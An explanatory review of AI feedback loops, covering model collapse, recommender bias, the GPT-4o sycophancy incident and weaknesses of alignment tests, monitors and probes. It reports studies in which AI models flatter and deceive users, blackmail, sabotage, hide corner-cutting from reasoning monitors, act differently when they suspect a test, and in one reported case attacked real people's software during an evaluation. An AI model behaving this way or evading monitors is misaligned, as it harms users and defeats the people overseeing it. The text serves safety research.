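Feedback loops take a new form in foundation models, which can train on text written by other models. Experiments have shown that this can happen and can cause harm, but whether it has harmed released models is still unknown. Kang and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that catastrophic failures were not yet widespread, and models have become much more capable since 2022 even as AI text has spread. This is strong evidence that released models have not undergone the collapse seen when synthetic data replace all real data. Jarvis and colleagues, despite their concerns, accept that such complete replacement is often unrealistic.

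Rising average scores are much weaker evidence against the milder harms of training on AI-written text than against severe ones. Models might have improved faster on human text, or they might have lost rare words and dialects that the usual benchmarks hardly cover. To detect such harms, researchers could train matched models on the same web data with and without the AI-written part, then compare them on rare subjects and small languages.

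Filtering helps, but it misses some AI-written text. If 30% of a collection is AI-written and a detector catches 90% of that while wrongly discarding 5% of the human text, about 4% of what remains is still AI-written. According to work that Jarvis and colleagues cite, larger datasets may stop bringing the usual gains when the share is only roughly 1%. The human text that the detector discards may also be mostly unusual writing, such as authentic dialect, so filtering could cause the loss of such writing that it was meant to prevent. Watermarks, which are hidden statistical signals that a developer adds to its model's output, could make detection more reliable, but only for models whose developers use them.

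Reliable records of where text came from would reduce guesswork. A developer can label its synthetic documents with the model that generated them, the date and any human source. A police department would similarly have to record which crimes its patrols discovered before it could apply the correction from the urn model. Developers should add synthetic data to the original human data, never replace it. Archives from before late 2022 are especially valuable because they contain little chatbot text, although they lack newer facts and language.

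Knowing which model wrote a document matters for safety even when the text looks harmless. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes experiments on "subliminal learning", in which a model with a preference for owls generated data unrelated to owls. Another model trained on those data acquired the preference, provided that both had started from the same base model. Filtering by content would not have caught the preference, but a record of which model wrote each document would at least have shown which documents to leave out.

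Developers should also keep a test set of documented human writing that includes small languages and dialects, and test every new generation of models on it. If AI-written text gets into the test set too, a model can score well just by resembling earlier models.

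## Feedback loops through user approval

People's reactions to a model's output can also become its training data. Recommender systems, which choose what to show people on shopping and video sites, were trained this way long before chatbots were. A video site retrains its model on records of what people watched, but people mostly watch what the site recommends.

### Clicks on what the system chose to show

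Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this loop with communities of 100 users whose tastes never changed. At each step, every user picked the item with the highest value of

n^(−0.8) × P

where n is the item's place in the list of recommendations and P is how much the user expects to enjoy it. An item in tenth place therefore had to look more than six times as appealing as the one in first place.

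The researchers compared how much similar users' choices overlapped with the overlap under an ideal recommender that knew everybody's tastes. After a single round of training, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then fell back to it. When the system retrained at every step, the overlap kept growing, but users did not enjoy their choices any more than before. The users who enjoyed their choices least were generally those whose choices had become most like those of similar users.

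The loop also biases tests. Held-out clicks collected under one recommender favour similar recommenders, because people seldom click on items that the original recommender ranked low.

The simulation is better evidence for the mechanism than for the amount of harm. On a real platform, nobody can observe what a user would have chosen without the recommendations. Some researchers have looked for natural experiments in platform data, but Chaney and colleagues say it is unclear how well those results generalise. Their result for a single round of training is a reason not to assume that every such loop escalates.

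### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. This excessive agreement and flattery is usually called sycophancy.

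OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and well liked. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

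OpenAI did not publish the weights of its signals, but a simple example shows how this could happen. Let M be an answer's score on the main signal, U its score from user ratings and w the weight on those ratings. The total reward is

R = (1 − w)M + wU

Suppose that correcting a user's mistake scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on user ratings, while flattering the user scores 0.6 and 0.9. The correction earns more reward as long as w, the weight on user ratings, is below 0.4. Two changes that each move a quarter of the weight to user ratings would therefore look harmless when tested separately, but together they would make flattery earn more reward than the correction.

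OpenAI did not catch the problem in its tests before release. Results were generally good in offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, but none of the offline tests used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small share of users who received the new version seemed to like it. These tests count thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so the kind of approval that had helped train the model also helped clear it for release. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

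By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first post on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. In a fuller account, it added that behaviour problems could now block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, take hands-on testing more seriously and sometimes let volunteers try a model first.

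### A single turn of the loop

The update resembles one round of retraining a recommender system. Users rated answers that ChatGPT had generated, training made the kinds of answers they rated highly more common, and users' approval of the updated model then counted as evidence that it had improved.

A recommender's errors compound as it is repeatedly retrained. OpenAI withdrew this update within days, and in its accounts of the incident it does not describe training a successor on ratings of the sycophantic answers. The incident is therefore evidence that one round of training can do harm, but not that the harm grows with each round. One round may be more dangerous in a language model than in a recommender, which can only pick from existing items, because a language model can write an agreeable answer on any subject.

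*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already tested repeated rounds in simulation, using a small safety-trained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, another model rated its answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the team trained it on those ratings. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal. In another setting, a booking tool failed without the user's knowledge, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

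Because these users were designed to reward bad answers, the team repeated the drug-and-theft experiment with only 2% of users responding this way. The model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, but gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

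An A/B test would be almost as bad at detecting such targeting. If 2% of users are affected, raising their approval from zero to 100% would raise overall approval by only two percentage points. Someone reading 100 random conversations would see no affected users about 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰), and a prepared test that includes no such users would never detect the targeting.

The remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved scores on the standard tests. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data stopped the false claims about bookings, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead. This problem also arises when developers train a model against a monitor. Williams and colleagues used no real users, so their results show that this kind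 of training can produce harmful behaviour but don't measure how often it does.

### How much do people reward agreement?

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that people rate agreement highly, so training on their ratings makes models agree more. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) checked whether people do rate agreement highly in three collections of human ratings. An automatic grader scored how agreeable each answer was and judged whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

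| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid workers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (site visitors) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement is modest, and much of it is reasonable because the user was often right. It is more worrying when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. In those cases, Chatbot Arena raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, raters preferred the less agreeable answer slightly more often, by 2.3 points. The preference for agreement therefore depends heavily on who rates the answers and what the developer asks them to judge.

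Training can amplify a small bias. In another experiment, the team trained a small Llama model with an automatic judge whose instructions either emphasised a value such as supportiveness or favoured its opposite. The gap in inappropriate agreement between the two resulting models grew from 0.3 points after 10 training steps to 3.0 after 1,000. The team had picked values likely to produce this effect, and randomly chosen values produced gaps in both directions.

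*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) poses a more serious challenge to the usual explanation. It measures sycophancy after each training stage in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using three benchmarks. After training on worked examples but before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

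The 92% figure makes the effect of preference training look slightly smaller than it is. On the benchmark of opinions, a model that ignores the user's views should score about 50%. Preference training raised one model, Tülu 3, from 84.8% to 92.0%, so about 83% of its final excess over 50% was there before that training. The worked examples may also indirectly reflect other people's approval, because many were written by frontier models that had been through preference training. Sycophancy could then pass from one model to another through synthetic text, as errors do in model collapse.

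Even so, the study is good evidence that sycophancy in these models does not come mainly from their own preference training. The largest increase late in training, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on the opinion benchmark, came from a final stage that used automatic rewards. But the experiment did not include ratings from a chatbot's own users, so it does not contradict OpenAI's account of the April update.

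### How common sycophancy is and what it does to users

Estimates of the rate of sycophancy depend heavily on how it is defined. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a test on medical and mathematical questions in which models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases, but switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7%. The higher figure includes cases where giving way to the user corrected a mistake.

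Because personal advice often has no right answer, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with people. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The charts in the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues suggest that such gaps are in percentage points. On general advice questions, human answers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and models' answers roughly 86%, a gap of about 47 points.

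The team also tested the models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The human figure is zero because the team chose only posts with that verdict. An individual reader would presumably also side with some of the posters, so the gap overstates how much models differ from a typical person.

Randomised experiments have measured the effects on users. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. On a seven-point scale, those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. The experiment measured intentions immediately after the conversation,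 so it is unknown whether fewer people made up.

The last finding casts doubt on OpenAI's plan to rely on long-term satisfaction. If people return more readily to a chatbot that flatters them, a developer who measures satisfaction by return visits will reward flattery too. Measuring over a longer period does not help if the developer is still measuring approval.

### Do newer models flatter less?

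In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), an automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. It was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they did not.

Anthropic then wrote artificial relationship dilemmas based on the situations that had caused trouble. During training, another copy of Claude graded the answers against the company's written principles, so the training did not target users' approval. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, and it also improved in other areas. Anthropic does not claim that the new data caused the improvement, because much else changed between the models.

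The comparison may also favour the newer model, because Anthropic built the test from conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. But each test began partway through one of those conversations, which made it harder for the new model to change course.

However, in November 2026 Губайловский reported in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* that two researchers, one of them Owen Queen of Stanford, had repeated tests of 50 known quirks on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Almost half of the quirks had practically vanished, but three had grown stronger, including sycophancy. One company may have reduced sycophancy while others did not, and the original test prompts may capture a different kind of agreement from Anthropic's conversations. The evidence therefore does not support a general claim that newer models flatter less.

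Features outside training can also increase sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models they tested. The average increase was 7.0 points, with a range from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Their profiles were synthetic, but MIT LIDS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports a similar result from two weeks of real conversations. The conversation history made four of five models more agreeable, and a stored profile had the largest effect.

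### Measuring benefit without asking for approval

Feedback loops through user approval persist in foundation models. As in recommender systems, the model learns from users' reactions to its own output, and controlled experiments show that sycophantic answers affect users' judgment. The main evidence that this loop caused harm in a released model is OpenAI's early assessment of one update. It is still unknown how much the loop contributes to sycophancy in general, or whether the harm has compounded over several releases.

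A developer that trains on user ratings should judge the result by a measure other than those ratings. For factual questions, it can check whether the model keeps a correct answer when the user objects. For personal disputes, it can present the same conflict to the model from each person's side, a method used in one of the benchmarks that Yang and colleagues ran. If the model tells both people they did nothing wrong, it has contradicted itself, and the developer can detect this without knowing who was at fault.

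Tests for sycophancy should include cases in which the user is right. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) warns that reducing sycophancy can make a model less responsive to new information in general. A model that learned to reject every objection would pass a test in which the user is always wrong.

Neither kind of test measures whether advice helped. To measure this, a developer could randomly assign consenting users to the old or new version and ask them some weeks later what they did and how it turned out, rather than how satisfied they were. The live experiment by Cheng and colleagues detected its effects with 800 people, which is few for a company with hundreds of millions of users. If approval rises while these outcomes get worse, the developer should hold back the release.

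The developer should also read the conversations in which approval rose most, since harm to a few users hardly changes an average. It should run every test with stored profiles switched on and repeat the tests after each update. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT, found that the behaviour of a model offered to software developers under the same name completely reversed within two months.

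## The same failures in alignment tests and monitors

Alignment tests, such as tests for sycophancy, measure whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Many give the model an artificial job that includes a chance to do something harmful, and count how often the model takes it. Once a model is in use, developers rely on monitors. A monitor is typically another AI model that reviews an agent's actions and the reasoning the agent writes down while planning them, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Developers can also use a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. A probe might be trained to flag lying.

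Developers build alignment tests and monitors from examples and judge them by scores, so these tools can fail in the same ways as a spam filter, but the stakes are higher. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. A flawed test or monitor could mislead people at any of these stages.

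### Training on cases like the test

In 2025 Anthropic published a test that placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas. In one, an agent reading company emails learns that an engineer is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models given this role blackmailed the engineer.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used this test in *Teaching Claude Why* to find which kinds of training improve a model's behaviour more widely. They mostly fine-tuned two older Claude models, which could not have memorised the test because they were pretrained before Anthropic published it. The main results are for Claude Sonnet 4 and are averaged over three scenarios, which tempt the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

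The team first used Claude to generate tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not misbehave. This helped only a little. They then generated new transcripts with an added instruction, for example to think carefully about ethics and act openly, and deleted the instruction before training. The model did not misbehave in these transcripts either, but it explained why more often, and training on these explanations worked much better.

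| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting them and giving ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users on the users' own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same pattern. It had trained on such dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas.

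This is training on the test task, which also inflated scores on multiple-choice exams. It does more damage in an alignment test because the score is meant to be a sign of a wider problem. Kutasov and colleagues point out that such training makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer overall.

### How far advice and reasons carried over

The last row of the table is for a model trained on a different kind of data, in which a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asks the model what to do. The model only gives advice in this data, but in the test it has to act, using tools. Training on 3 million tokens of advice still worked as well on the test as training on 85 million tokens of similar dilemmas. The model trained on advice also had the best overall result for misbehaviour in the audit.

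The advice data also differed in quality. Claude had rewritten every answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. Kutasov and colleagues describe no such step for the dilemmas, so the comparison does not show how much of the benefit came from the unfamiliar situation and how much from better answers. The audit was also Anthropic's own, and it presumably favours the principles that the rewriting taught.

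Another experiment used training data that resembled the test even less. The team trained a base model on documents about the constitution, together with fictional stories about AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. While 19% is still high, the drop is good evidence that some training carries over to situations it does not resemble.

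Good behaviour does not carry over to every situation. In one scenario, Sonnet 4 was much more likely to sabotage cancer research when the AI was given a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on the name. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier experiments, which found that some data generalise better than others on a limited set of tests. New scenarios also keep exposing new failures. A year after the blackmail test, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues described four more failures in frontier models in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

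A developer should therefore keep some alignment tests entirely separate from training and from the people and prompts that generate the training data. Suppose misbehaviour falls from 22% to 1% on the kind of test the developer trained for, but only from 20% to 18% on the separate tests. The second result better predicts how the model will behave in a new situation.

### A penalty on written reasoning

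A monitor can stop working when its verdicts are used in training. During reinforcement learning, models sometimes cut corners, such as by writing a program that only prints the answers needed to pass its tests. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for cutting corners accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

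The model openly discussed cutting corners in 61% fewer cases, but this does not show that it cut fewer corners, because the share of cut corners that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have recorded an improvement and missed the concealment.

The 61% drop could overstate the improvement. Suppose both figures count only corners that the model actually cut. Of 1,000 such cases without the penalty, 888 would be open and 112 hidden. With the penalty, about 346 would be open and 198 hidden. The total would have fallen by 46%, not 61%, and the number of hidden cases would have risen by 77%. If the 61% also includes cases in which the model only considered cutting a corner, the total might not have fallen at all.

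Penalizing a model for mentioning that it cut a corner discourages the mention more reliably than the act. Suppose an honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.6, cutting a corner earns 1, and the penalty for mentioning it is 0.7. Cutting a corner openly then earns 0.3, which is worse than honesty, but doing it silently still earns 1. The GPT-4o update had a similar flaw, because user approval helped both to train the model and to clear it for release. Both are examples of what economists call Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.

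Google gave the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This rule is sensible but may not keep the reasoning informative. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Neither change is known to come from penalising the reasoning.

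Developers should therefore check actions separately from reasoning. In a sample of training tasks, they can identify shortcuts from the finished work and measure what share of them appear in the model's reasoning. If that share falls while the monitor reports fewer problems, they should stop trusting the monitor's count.

### When a model can tell a test from real use

A spam filter applies the same rule to test emails and future ones, so a developer can reduce dataset shift by collecting more realistic test emails. But a language model may also respond to signs that it is being tested, such as a company with an implausible name or a suspiciously convenient chance to misbehave. If these signs change the model's behavior, a larger test that contains them will be just as misleading.

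Recognising a public benchmark such as BrowseComp can help an agent find the answers. In an alignment test, recognition can affect the very behaviour that the test is supposed to measure. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate a when it takes a situation for a test and at rate b when it does not. Let q be the share of test cases that it takes for tests, and r the share of real cases that it mistakes for tests. If nothing else differs between testing and use,

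rate in testing = qa + (1 − q)b

rate in use = ra + (1 − r)b

rate in use − rate in testing = (q − r)(b − a)

For example, let q be 96%, r 5%, a 1% and b 10%. The model then misbehaves in about 1.4% of test cases but about 9.6% of cases in use. If a and b are equal, the test is accurate even when the model recognises every test case. A developer therefore needs to know both how often the model recognises a test and how much a and b differ.

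The 96% figure comes from AISI's pre-release test of a version of Claude Mythos 5.2, and is the share of cases in which the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Considering the possibility is weaker than believing it, so q could be much lower. But few cases remain for comparison. In a test with 500 cases, there would be only 20 in which the model didn't consider the possibility. Even if it behaved perfectly in all 20, its true rate of misbehaviour in such cases could be as high as about 14%. Those 20 would probably also differ from the rest in other ways, such as offering less obvious temptations.

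In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic allows the model to recognise a test but asks it to behave the same way regardless. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by cheema (2026), calls this property evaluation invariance and argues that Anthropic has not measured it well enough.

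The essay draws on Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2. An investigator examined each transcript with tools for reading the model's activations, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 how strongly the model treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant that treating it as a test had shaped a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures are more informative than a count of how often the model suspected a test, because they concern its choices. But they depend on the judge's view of what caused each choice, and according to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether awareness of being tested made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

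### What awareness does to behaviour

When OpenAI told its agents about a monitor, they wrote noticeably less reasoning, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. This intervention measured how much the agents wrote, not how often they misbehaved.

An incident at AISI in July 2026 suggests that models can behave worse when they suspect a test. During a cybersecurity evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which spreads harmful code through software that other people rely on, against real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid justifications.

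The mistaken belief may not have caused the attacks. Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so its remarks about simulation were an unreliable guide to why it acted. This evidence is not conclusive, because an answer to a direct question may not reflect what influenced the model while it was working, and the replications really were simulations. The investigators found similar results in models from other companies, though the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

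Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Good behaviour calls for more caution, because a model that behaves well while suspecting a test has shown only that it can behave well under those conditions. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being evaluated explains the difference.

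A randomised comparison could help to settle it. Evaluators would give a model many tasks with the same temptation, and randomly add either a sign of testing or an equally prominent detail suggesting ordinary use. They would confirm that the detail changed how often the model suspected a test, then compare the rates of misbehaviour. If suspicion rose from 20% to 80% of cases and misbehaviour fell from 8% to 2%, the estimated effect of suspicion would be

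(2 − 8) / (0.8 − 0.2) = −10 percentage points

This assumes that the added detail affects behaviour only by changing how strongly the model suspects it is being tested. If the rate of misbehaviour hardly changed, and there were enough cases to detect a change, that would support relying on the test. Developers should also compare test results with logs of similar tasks in real use, where there are fewer signs of testing. Until they have such evidence, they should not remove other safeguards just because a model rarely misbehaves on an alignment test.

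### Probes that learn tone instead of lying

If models write down less of their reasoning, monitors will have less text to check. Lindsey gives this as a reason to inspect activations directly, as probes do. But probes need training examples, which can contain spurious correlations. For instance, a developer who has no natural examples of a model deliberately underperforming might create artificial ones. The probe may then learn to detect signs of how the examples were made instead of the underperformance, much as some COVID-19 detectors learned to recognise where an X-ray came from.

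Researchers used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, to test what classifiers learn from such data. They chose 37 features of text, such as whether it is in Spanish, contains computer code, has an emotional tone or makes false claims. They then trained each classifier on text in which two features always occurred together. In one example, the classifier saw only Spanish text with code and English text without code. When they tested it on Spanish text without code and English text with code, they found that it had learned to classify text by language.

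The researchers repeated this for 663 pairs of features and found that they could give each feature a single number, its strength. The difference between two features' strengths predicted how strongly a classifier would favour one over the other, much as chess ratings predict results. For pairs not used to calculate the strengths, they correctly predicted the favoured feature 96.5% of the time for probes and 92.4% of the time for fine-tuned models.

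Lying, sycophancy and harmful advice were among the weakest features. A classifier that could have used either emotional tone or lying used tone. When given an unemotional passage of entirely false sentences, it based its label on the lack of emotion.

A simple calculation explains why probes do this. Let u be the average change in activations from unemotional to emotional text, and v the average change from true to false text. If the training data contain only emotional lies and unemotional truths, the two groups lie at (u + v)/2 and −(u + v)/2, measured from the midpoint between them. A simple probe scores a passage by how far it lies in the direction u + v, and calls it a lie if the score is positive. An unemotional lie is at (v − u)/2, so its score is

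(u + v) · (v − u)/2 = (|v|² − |u|²)/2

If tone changes the activations three times as much as lying does (|u| = 3 and |v| = 1), the score is (1 − 9)/2 = −4, so the probe classifies the lie as true.

These experiments are a severe test, since two features rarely occur together every time in real data. Another language model wrote most of the passages, so a "lie" was a false claim in text the tested model had not written. A model that knowingly deceives a user might produce different activations, which could be easier or harder for a probe to detect. AI tools also ran most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. But the ranking of features for probes was almost identical in four other models, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99, so it is probably not specific to one small model.

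The same weakness could affect post-training. A reward model scores answers so that another model can learn from them. The researchers trained one on examples in which better answers also had a particular style, and it tended to learn the same features as the classifiers. A reward model meant to favour honesty could therefore favour a tone that honest answers happened to share.

Telling the classifier what to look for helped fine-tuned classifiers but barely affected probes. Fine-tuned classifiers also became better at picking up the safety features in a 27-billion-parameter model, most clearly for harmful advice. A developer with imperfect training data may therefore do better to fine-tune a monitor with explicit instructions than to rely on a probe.

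Better data can help both. Adding one of the missing combinations, labeled by the intended feature, let classifiers handle the other in 69% of cases. Most of the failures involved safety features such as lying. A developer training a lie detector should therefore collect all four combinations of tone and truth in similar numbers. Tone then cancels out of the difference between the lies and the truths in the calculation above, leaving only v.

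The developer also needs to repeat this for other likely cues, such as topic, answer length and how the examples were generated. It should then report worst-group accuracy on examples from a source that supplied no training data.
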